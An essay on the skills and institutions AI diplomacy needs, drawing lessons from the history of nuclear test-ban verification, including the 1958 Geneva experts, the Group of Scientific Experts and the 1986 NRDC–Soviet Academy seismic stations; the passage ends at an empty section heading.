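# Skills and Institutions for AI Diplomacy

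## What diplomacy on AI involves and which skills it needs

AI diplomacy is negotiation and regular contact across borders about the risks, rules and uses of AI. It involves governments, scientists, former officials, research institutes and the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The field is young. AI reached the agenda of a summit between the American and Chinese presidents only in 2023, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes, and the two governments held their first official talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. By then, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 summit in Britain. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025) discusses such official steps alongside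 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from the two countries.

Diplomats also use AI tools in their own work. Blomquist, in *Expert Insight*, an essay for the Oxford China Policy Lab, distinguishes this "AI in diplomacy" from "the diplomacy of AI". *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes systems that draft speeches, sort consular email and simulate negotiations, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports on chatbots that help citizens in trouble abroad. The skills for the two overlap only partly. Polishing press statements with a chatbot, for example, teaches an officer little about how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

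The parties negotiate mostly about AI models, which are programs that companies produce by adjusting billions of numbers until the program handles its training data well. Training takes computing power, meaning specialised chips in large data centres. Developers don't write a model's abilities into it line by line, so they discover many of them afterwards through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some governments back bodies that run these tests, usually called AI institutes for short, such as the UK AI Security Institute. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run code or send messages, so its mistakes have effects outside its conversation with the user.

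### From the agenda to the inspection

A negotiation between states has roughly seven stages. The parties set an agenda, prepare their positions, meet, draft a text, translate it, carry it out and check each other's compliance.

AI talks can fail over the agenda, as they did in Geneva. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a recorded conversation between two former American officials, Ryan Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared because each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. Setting an agenda takes someone who knows which dangers worry both governments. Hass would start with AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. His colleague R. David Edelman adds terrorists with biological weapons, but doubts whether two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

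Preparing a position is largely work inside one's own government. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its manual for American diplomats, sets out the procedure for treaties and other significant agreements. No official may open negotiations, or even exploratory discussions, without written authorisation from the Secretary of State or a delegate. The request goes first to the department's lawyers, its office for relations with Congress and every agency with a substantial interest. It must include a legal memorandum and show whether the agreement would cost money that the budget does not provide. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, credited the State, Defense and Energy departments and the uniformed military in Senate testimony with shaping the treaty's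 substance. These are all parts of government, and an AI company that built the model under discussion has no fixed place among them.

The same manual bars negotiators from presenting anything beyond their instructions as an American position, and permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign. Negotiators therefore need to know the limits of their mandate and have people nearby who can judge a technical counter-offer on the spot. *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Rose Gottemoeller at the ACA Annual Meeting* (Gottemoeller, 2010) describes how New START's delegations managed this. Many of the experts on both sides had inspected the other country's missile and bomber bases under an earlier treaty, START. The American delegation probably had as many Russian speakers as the Russian delegation had English speakers, many of them former inspectors. The two sides finished in a year, whereas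 START took more than nine. Gottemoeller said that the inspectors' experience "helped enormously with the pace", which is plausible, though it cannot account for the whole difference. The negotiators also had older treaties to build on, a deliberate effort by both governments to improve relations, and two presidents who stepped in when the talks stalled.

Drafting an agreement then takes people from several professions. NTI's *New START Treaty* explains that New START has three layers, each more detailed than the one before: the treaty text, a protocol and technical annexes. An agreement on AI would probably need something similar. Suppose two states promised to send each other a notification, in an agreed format, of any serious incident with AI agents. A lawyer could write that promise in one sentence, but engineers would have to help define what counts as an incident, decide whether a failed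 attempt counts, and work out how soon a company could know that an incident had occurred.

Translation is a separate stage because treaties commonly declare both language versions equally authentic, so neither can correct the other. Before the United States signs, a State Department language officer must certify that the two texts "have the same meaning in all substantive respects". In The Moscow Times' *The Art of Diplomatic Translation*, a department translator describes one or two linguists comparing the Russian and English texts side by side. Under State Department rules (2014), responsible officers on each negotiating side also compare the prepared originals with each other and with the agreed drafts. A linguist without technical knowledge can approve a sentence that reads well in both languages but commits the two states to different things.

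After countries sign an agreement, they face years of routine work. New START required data exchanges every six months, frequent notifications, a unique identifier for each missile and heavy bomber, and on-site inspections. Such measures support verification, which means checking by agreed technical means that a party keeps a commitment. AI systems are awkward to check. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be in many places at once, because it is a set of files that its owner can copy, and retraining one copy can make it behave differently from the others. Data centres are easier to find, but counting their chips shows little about what runs on them.

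Verification also trains future negotiators. The Arms Control Association's *New START* describes each American-Russian treaty as building on lessons from carrying out earlier ones, with 15 years of mutual inspections under START before New START replaced it. No AI agreement has yet given anyone comparable practice in examining the other side's systems.

### Four kinds of skill

The stages draw on four kinds of skill, in changing proportions.

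Technical skill means knowing enough about models, evaluations, computing power and agents to tell a workable proposal from an empty one. The same model can pass or fail an evaluation depending on the tools and number of attempts the testers allow, so a promise to "test before release" means little until the parties agree on those conditions. Linguistic skill covers interpreting, translation and the slower work of agreeing what a term means in each language. Negotiating skill means working within a mandate and judging what to offer first, what to hold back and when a refusal is final. Diplomats also need to know how the other side's government works, including which offices can approve a proposal, what they fear and whom they have to consult, because otherwise they may spend a week persuading someone who has no power to agree.

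Blomquist thinks diplomacy needs more people who come close to having all four, whom she calls "360-degree diplomats". On the technical side, she asks only for a grasp of basics such as training data and performance benchmarks, not a doctorate. She also notes that a Chinese AI researcher may have more in common with an American AI researcher than either has with the policymakers at home, so interpreting between professions is as much a part of the job as interpreting between languages. Blomquist concedes that few people have this range. Her essay is also partly promotional, since it invites applications for the lab's own fellowship.

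The Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), which grew out of a meeting that Britain's academy of sciences held with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), sets a lower standard. Policymakers need a minimum of scientific literacy, or at least access to others who have it. That standard would allow a team of specialists. But access to advisers is not enough if diplomats cannot follow them, because those diplomats also cannot tell when they need advice. Martin Wählisch, a former United Nations adviser, similarly writes in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Imagining Diplomacy in a Digital-First Era* (2025) that diplomats can no longer treat technology as a "black box". The New START delegations suggest a middle course. They were teams in which many members had two of the skills, typically weapons expertise and the other side's language.

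### Official talks, unofficial dialogue and third parties

Diplomats sort their meetings into tracks by who attends. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak for their states. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together private experts and former officials, and its results bind no government. Track 1.5 mixes private experts with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. Burgess and Burgess (2010), in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, note that some practitioners also use the term "Track 1.5" when officials authorise a private person to act as their go-between.

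The State Department's rule on written authorisation helps explain why people use unofficial forms of diplomacy. An American official needs written approval even to explore whether a treaty might be possible, while a professor does not speak for the state and can simply ask. Edelman, who has worked both as an official and outside government, says Track 2 is valuable because governments keep complete deniability and private experts have time for the hundred hours of discussion and the fifty-page studies that officials cannot manage. Track 1.5 allows less of that freedom but gives more direct access to decision-makers. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) adds that Track 1.5 can keep a private channel open when official talks break down.

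Edelman and Hass take part in an unofficial dialogue, so they are hardly neutral about its value. USIP points to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1. This is a strong example but a selected one, because dialogues that achieve nothing leave little to cite. The conditions for success are more useful to know. According to the Royal Society's 2010 report, the private participants must remain credible and influential, and the official side must recognise that their work has a role. When the American and Soviet academies of science met during the Cold War, both openly acknowledged that they would report back to their political leaders. USIP calls such arrangements transfer mechanisms, and they can be as simple as a confidential memo. Governments can also stop a dialogue by refusing a visa.

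A third-party body is an organisation, neither a state nor an AI company, that carries information or proposals between them. It may host a dialogue, advise one side or vouch for facts that neither side would accept from the other. Its role can grow. Burgess and Burgess recount how Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began by building personal relationships between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels and ended up running the peace talks by the rules of official diplomacy.

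### Companies hold the knowledge

Much of this practice comes from nuclear arms control and only partly transfers to AI. When American diplomats needed to know about a warhead or a missile, they asked another part of their own government. *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), by the Royal Society and the AAAS, describes control of AI and quantum computing as lying outside governments, and calls this a massive shift from the era of nuclear weapons. According to the report, Amazon alone spent $85 billion on research and development in 2023. Some companies already hold what are in effect diplomatic talks with foreign governments, with no diplomat from their own country present.

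A state can promise only what it can make its companies do, and it may have to rely on those companies to learn what a promise would involve. Yet the companies may have no seat in the negotiations. Edelman notes that when the United Nations calls something "intergovernmental", it generally means that neither companies nor civil society are invited. He raises this as an objection to the popular proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He says that the private sector invented AI with much help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it.

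Governments still make law and restrict chip exports, and some have their own testers at AI institutes. But a foreign ministry preparing a position on AI has to get some of its facts from firms with a commercial interest in the result, a problem that Gottemoeller's team did not face to nearly the same degree.

### Where science diplomacy fits

The wider name for work between laboratories and foreign ministries is science diplomacy. In 2010 the Royal Society and the AAAS divided it into three:

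- Science in diplomacy is scientific advice for foreign policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research for governments, is the standard example.
- Diplomacy for science is the use of diplomacy to make joint research possible, as with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that many countries are building together.
- Science for diplomacy is cooperation in research that improves relations between states. CERN, the European physics laboratory, enabled some of the first post-war contacts between German and Israeli scientists.

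The two organisations replaced this scheme in 2025 because people mixed up the similar names and many activities fitted more than one heading. The new version has two parts, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science", and the second now includes sanctions and other measures that restrict research. The categories still overlap. The 2010 report placed Track 2 under science for diplomacy, which the revision folds into "science impacting diplomacy", but the revision discusses Track 2 under "diplomacy impacting science". Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) object in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* that the new framework oversimplifies the realities of power, politics and expertise.

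For AI, the change in tone matters more than the change in categories. The 2010 report described scientific values as universal and treated science mainly as a way to build ties between countries. Its successor acknowledges that science can also cause rivalry, including over AI. It gives the example of the recently renewed agreement on scientific cooperation between the United States and China, which leaves out sensitive technologies such as AI and semiconductors. Researchers in the two countries still write more papers together than those of any other pair, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and some of that work is on AI safety.

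### Five questions for comparing cases

Efforts as different as a treaty delegation and a scientists' workshop become comparable through five plain questions.

Diplomacy on AI needs people who know the technology. They may come from a ministry, a university or a company, and this affects how far the other side can trust the facts. It also needs people who speak the languages, ideally ones who also understand the subject. The participants' standing depends on whether they have signed instructions, quiet approval or mere toleration. Funding matters too. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons in a personal capacity, began in 1957 after the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton offered to sponsor a meeting. Private money can start a dialogue that no government would fund, but it can also run out or raise doubts about whose interests the dialogue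 serves.

Treaties expire, but the expertise people gain from carrying them out can last longer. When the START arms control treaty lapsed in 2009, inspectors trained under it were already negotiating its replacement on both sides.

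## The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban

Unlike New START's negotiators, the seismologists who worked on a ban on nuclear tests had no earlier treaty to learn from. They spent decades designing and rehearsing the monitoring system that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would need before governments concluded the treaty in 1996. An earlier attempt by scientists, in the late 1950s, had failed within eighteen months.

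### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had made a test ban a serious proposal. The United States wanted a control system before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower suggested that scientists study whether anyone could monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that the question was political, but agreed to the study in May 1958.

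*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains, however, that the two governments had agreed to different things. Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would fill in the details, but the US government meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

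The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat opposite scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American Secretary of State said he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. Even so, the three American delegates were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman.

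The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder because, like earthquakes, they send out P-waves, the fastest seismic waves. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up. In an earthquake, masses of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. Background noise hides that first movement when the signal is weak. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the smaller the blast a network has to detect, the more earthquakes it has to rule out. The experts had data from one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the force of 1,700 tons of TNT).

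Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion or larger would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan. They did not settle whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to an inspection or a state could veto the inspection.

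The agreement broke down that winter. In October 1958 the United States began Hardtack II, a test series with several underground explosions. In January an American negotiator told Tsarapkin that, according to the new data, a given explosion matched far more earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Penney's network would reach its 90% at about 20 kilotons instead of five.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then worked out that a nuclear explosion could be muffled. A bomb set off in a large enough cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, so the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. Barth points out that, with a reduction that large, the network would miss a bomb with twenty times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. An American government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Experiments with chemical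 explosives supported the theory but suggested a factor below 300. Soviet officials asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

### Two readings of the same explosions

In late 1959 the experts met again and argued over the Hardtack data. The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *Y* in kilotons by

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

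and the Soviet experts by

*M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*.

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the two formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. This difference affects how many earthquakes a network would have to tell apart from a one-kiloton test, which the Americans put at 25,000 a year and the Soviet experts at 3,000. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the delegations disagreed most about small explosions, which a cheat would be most likely to try.

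Part of the gap arose because the Soviet experts left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, while the Americans included those stations. Barth found that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality", even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a ban. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter, presented the muffling theory with Latter, an opponent. The data were thin enough to support either reading. Barth found no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement.

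Both sides were partly wrong. By 1981, seismologists had derived a formula for the Nevada test site that gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' estimates. A 1992 formula for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, gives 4.45, so a test there was easier to detect than even the Soviet experts had claimed. An American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

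By then the chance to ban underground tests had passed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Better seismology might not have saved the wider ban. The US Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's bombs, opposed one anyway, and in 1961 the United States was still asking for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory while the Soviet Union offered three. But Richards and Zavales identify a mistake in how governments used their experts. Scientists can estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but governments kept asking them to decide whether that number was acceptable, which is a political question.

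### The Pentagon pays for seismology

One useful result of the failure was more money for seismology. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, which met to study the new data, also recommended spending about $18 million a year on the field, up from about $0.7 million. Congress provided the money, and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, spent it through Project Vela, whose seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. Barth writes that government funding grew more than thirtyfold and that seismology went from a small academic discipline to a large enterprise of universities, industry and the military.

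Before Vela, only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, and they kept paper records that outsiders rarely saw. The programme paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments, most of them outside the United States, so researchers could directly compare recordings from many countries for the first time. The recordings also gave important support to the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built Penney's network. Richards and Zavales estimate that his network would have made monitoring about ten times better.

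The Defense Department thus opposed the ban, but it paid for the science that would make a ban verifiable because it also used the same instruments to gather intelligence on Soviet tests. Supporters of AI diplomacy may likewise find unlikely funders in ministries that need the same knowledge for another purpose.

### A standing group in Geneva

Experts kept meeting at the multilateral disarmament talks in Geneva in the 1960s and early 1970s. After one such meeting in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They pressed for a permanent body with a clear political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the group that followed. Sweden put the idea to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (later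 the Conference on Disarmament), which set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976.

The group had a narrow mandate to specify an international monitoring system, consisting of a network of seismic stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to process the data. Twenty-one member states sent people to at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria. Six more countries, including Norway and Australia, came by invitation. China joined in the 1980s.

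The group never had to decide whether a test ban was a good idea. Dahlman writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that governments saw its work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a commitment to begin them. A state that opposed a ban could therefore take part without conceding anything. The group also stayed away from the question of how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which had wrecked the talks in 1959. Although "identify" was in its full name, the group acknowledged in its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had not yet addressed this question. It concentrated on when and where an event had happened and how large it was, and left governments to judge whether the event was a bomb.

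Members also had time. The group met for about four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, both Swedes, although international bodies usually rotate the post. Dahlman calls the meetings the tip of an iceberg, because hundreds of people at home were building stations and writing software to test what the group proposed. Their governments paid for this, and he thinks the official mandate made it easier for them to do so. He is describing his own work, but his point about money is hard to dispute, since seismic stations cost much more than travel to meetings.

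This way of working was slow. According to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, every report, procedure and data format needed unanimous agreement. Some states objected for years to sharing continuous recordings, and dropped their objections only with the political changes around the end of the Cold War.

The Conference supplied the meeting rooms and issued the group's reports in several languages. For daily work, the experts relied more on standard message formats that any country's computer could read. In the 1991 test, fewer than 2% of about 36,000 messages contained format errors.

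### Three rehearsals

The group tested its designs in three large trials, mostly on natural earthquakes. The figures come from Dahlman and the group's 1991 report.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data sent | Measurements taken from recordings | Measurements and sections of the recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
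| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

In 1984 the stations sent short lists of arrival times and amplitudes, mainly over the telex links that weather services used. A centre that received only these numbers could not examine the signal itself. The second test added the recordings, which improved the estimates of depth. Depth matters because an event deeper than any drill can reach cannot be a bomb.

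The second test ran for 42 days and revealed many faults. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the system picked up many quarry blasts there and covered Africa and South America thinly. Roughly a fifth of the 65,000 signal detections arrived late, and analysts could match fewer than half of the detections to an event. Final bulletins usually came out a day or two behind schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late. The four centres were supposed to reach essentially the same results, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four.

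That last fault led the experts to change the design to a single centre. Having several was politically attractive, since Moscow and Washington each had one, but reconciling their results proved too complicated.

The third test began full operation in January 1995 at a prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, funded by the US Defense Department. A database failure that May stopped the centre's bulletin for a week. Even in 2000, analysts were rejecting about half the events that the software proposed and adding about a tenth of the final list by hand. The centre also gave two teams of analysts the same data to process independently, an experiment that would have been useful in 1959. Their results differed mainly for the weakest events, near the network's detection limit. By then the analysts had common procedures and much better data, and nobody was asking them whether the results justified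 a treaty.

### What the treaty took over

Much of the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty came from the group. Dahlman traces its basic design to the group's proposal of 1978. The division into about 50 primary stations and a larger auxiliary network came out of the second test. The seismic network also served as a model for the treaty's three other monitoring technologies, which detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, took over bulletin production from Arlington in February 2000 and received the last of the software in 2002.

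Console notes that many of the group's members became CTBTO staff or national delegates to its working group on verification, and that analysts trained in Arlington supported the Vienna centre after 2000. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute involved in the effort from early on, still sends experts to that working group (NORSAR, 2025). According to the Japan Geoscience Union (JpGU), more than 90% of the system's 337 planned facilities were operating by 2025.

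The tests led to training for experts from poorer countries, because a global network needs stations in places with few seismologists. In 1991 some countries took part only because others ran their national data centres or extracted their data for them. During the third test, NORSAR (1996) helped national centres connect existing stations to the prototype centre in Arlington, and visitors from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run and evaluate it.

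The CTBTO now trains station operators and the staff of national data centres, and it has paid for experts from developing countries to attend its technical meetings. In 2021 it also launched a research fellowship with the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a Russian think tank, in which young scholars attend webinars with experts and diplomats and do research on the treaty (CTBTO, 2026). China funded a document that the programme produced in 2026. A country that cannot analyse the recordings has to rely on another government's interpretation of them. Webinars can introduce a newcomer to the field and its people, but they are a poor substitute for months of processing real data.

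### A treaty that is still not in force

The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. In 2015 eight of them had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States (Global Issues, *Call for Global Ban on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, 2015). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, as the European Leadership Network notes. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so inspection, which the experts left unresolved in 1958, is still the weak point in practice.

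Technical preparation evidently could not create the political will to conclude a treaty, but it made the treaty quick to write once governments wanted one. They negotiated the text between 1994 and 1996, when they already had a tested design and a running prototype. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019), which proposes a similar group for nuclear disarmament, credits the GSE with keeping the idea of a ban alive at a time of "little or no political appetite" for it.

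The group may also have helped governments delay a ban, since they could point to its work while they went on testing. Khrushchev had dismissed technical talks in the 1950s as a delaying tactic. AI diplomacy faces the same risk. A standing group of experts costs little and is worth having even if no treaty comes, as long as governments don't use its unfinished work as a reason to put off decisions they could already make.

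The monitoring network works even without the treaty in force. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, it can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear test explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* argues that governments should consider separating the network's future from the treaty's to protect the investment, even though doing so would be politically damaging.

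### Why AI is harder

Seismology had advantages that AI lacks. Earthquakes gave the experts a free, constant supply of harmless data to practise on. The data also had civilian users, including the American and international agencies that catalogue earthquakes. These agencies' bulletins improved markedly once they could draw on the third test. A country could join to help its own earthquake research.

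AI has no natural equivalent. Evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities can produce information that would help an attacker, and the most capable models belong to companies that guard them. AI also changes faster. The group's 1978 design was still a sound basis for a treaty eighteen years later, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. A similar group for AI would do better to agree on testing methods and reporting formats than on the details of any particular system. AI institutes have taken a small step in this direction by running joint tests on models.

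Some of the seismology was secret, though. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), written by Canada's delegate, is headed "Confidential", although the session was largely technical. Governments also kept the yields of their tests secret, and without those nobody could reliably work out how magnitude related to yield. The experts made progress by sharing data on earthquakes, which were not secret, and leaving each state to judge the explosions. This still left a gap at the Soviet test site, where the rock carried signals unusually well and Western scientists had no instruments of their own. They got seismic stations in Kazakhstan only when a private American group installed them, ten years after the official experts first met.

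## A private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, 1986 to 1989

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental organisation from New York, installed the seismometers in Kazakhstan. Official talks on a complete test ban had stopped under President Carter, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan did not resume them. The Group of Scientific Experts was still designing its network in Geneva. NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and six weeks later American seismologists were working near the main Soviet test site.

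### Pugwash and the contacts behind the agreement

The project drew on contacts that dated partly from the Pugwash conferences. The first conference, in 1957, brought 22 scientists from ten countries to Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for dialogue on nuclear weapons. The organisers wanted participants to be independent, but Communist governments chose their delegates and prepared them to follow the party line (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). Some Western delegates were also close to their governments. Jerome Wiesner, for example, was President Kennedy's science adviser.

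It is uncertain how much Pugwash contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits the conferences with laying the groundwork for it. But Lodovica Clavarino, one of the historians in the 2019 forum, thinks their influence on governments is probably the hardest question to answer. Her colleague John Krige suggests looking at radioactive fallout, which early Pugwash meetings paid much attention to. The State Department's history links the treaty to public concern about fallout, so Pugwash could plausibly have contributed by adding to that concern, although mass protest movements were raising the same alarm.

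It is easier to trace an influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. American participants worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues that such defences were dangerous because each country had to remain able to retaliate. In *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that two Soviet participants, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, became important advocates of the treaty.

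Von Hippel describes Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, as the heir to both men. Velikhov also had other contacts with Americans. From 1982 he chaired a Soviet committee that met its counterpart from the US National Academy of Sciences, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and he often visited Princeton's fusion laboratory. He was wearing a Princeton tie when von Hippel first met him, in Moscow in 1983. His deputy, Roald Sagdeev, spoke excellent English. The Americans knew much less about the Soviets. Von Hippel says his group had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev before he became Soviet leader in March 1985, and only then learned that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising him.

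### The agreement of May 1986

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration, which wanted to develop new weapons, declined. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones in Kazakhstan. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov raised the idea of inviting a credible third party to check.

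Von Hippel found three candidates, and they travelled to Moscow in May 1986. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, could not monitor a moratorium unless the United States joined it. The seismologist Jack Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey, which the administration would not allow to take part. That left NRDC and its nuclear physicist, Thomas Cochran, who had brought Adrian DeWind, the chairman of NRDC's board, to sign for the organisation. Cochran presented his plan on 22 May, and on 28 May DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement to set up jointly staffed stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and near the American one in Nevada.

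NRDC now needed seismologists, instruments and money. Aaron Tovish of the parliamentarians' group had found Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, who recruited colleagues from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and the University of Nevada. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Scripps lent most of the first instruments, and the US government granted an export licence in little more than a week.

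The team set up its first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July. The Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the project in a resolution dated the same day, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It also told the propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station.

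According to Cochran, Velikhov already had government approval for the basic idea in May. But the late date of the resolution fits a story Velikhov told von Hippel, in which hardliners in the Politburo opposed the plan, Gorbachev suggested dropping it, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The exchange rests on Velikhov's word, but Hoffman (2010), who used Soviet party documents in *The Glasnost tours*, also reports strong opposition from the military.

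### What the stations measured

By the end of August 1986 the two teams had three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The first instruments stood on the surface. The hosts drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep in the granite for the second set, worth over $600,000, so that high-frequency seismometers could work away from surface noise.

The Soviet Union conducted no tests in the first seven months. The seismologists recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. Evernden, Archambeau and a third seismologist had argued that 40 such stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if a violator muffled the explosion by setting it off in a cavity. They assumed that the Soviet Union had enough quiet sites and that its rock carried high-frequency waves well.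 The early data were consistent with both assumptions, but three stations were too few to prove them for the whole country.

The recordings of American tests also bore on Washington's accusation that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit the two countries set for underground tests in 1974. The accusation depended on seismic readings, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were because Kazakh rock carries signals so well. Seismologists could correct for this if they knew how much strength a wave lost between the two test sites. A wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. By measuring those tests in Kazakhstan, seismologists could calculate the loss and then estimate Soviet yields from recordings made in Nevada. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet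 compliance. Seismologists using other data had already reached that conclusion.

To satisfy the Soviet military, Velikhov and Cochran had agreed that the monitors would be switched off if Soviet testing resumed, which it did on 26 February 1987. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station to have the instruments shut down and sealed. The team could restart them after another visit the day after the test. Transport was so difficult that the stations were off about half the time over the next two months. Cochran argued that this did little scientific harm. The project was meant to show that nobody could hide an unannounced test, and the shutdowns gave NRDC advance notice of the announced ones.

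Even so, the stations could not record the explosions that a monitoring network is meant to detect. As a partial substitute, the teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons next to the test site in September 1987 to show how sensitive the instruments were. NRDC invited three American congressmen and a group of reporters to watch, Cochran recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011).

### Washington's response

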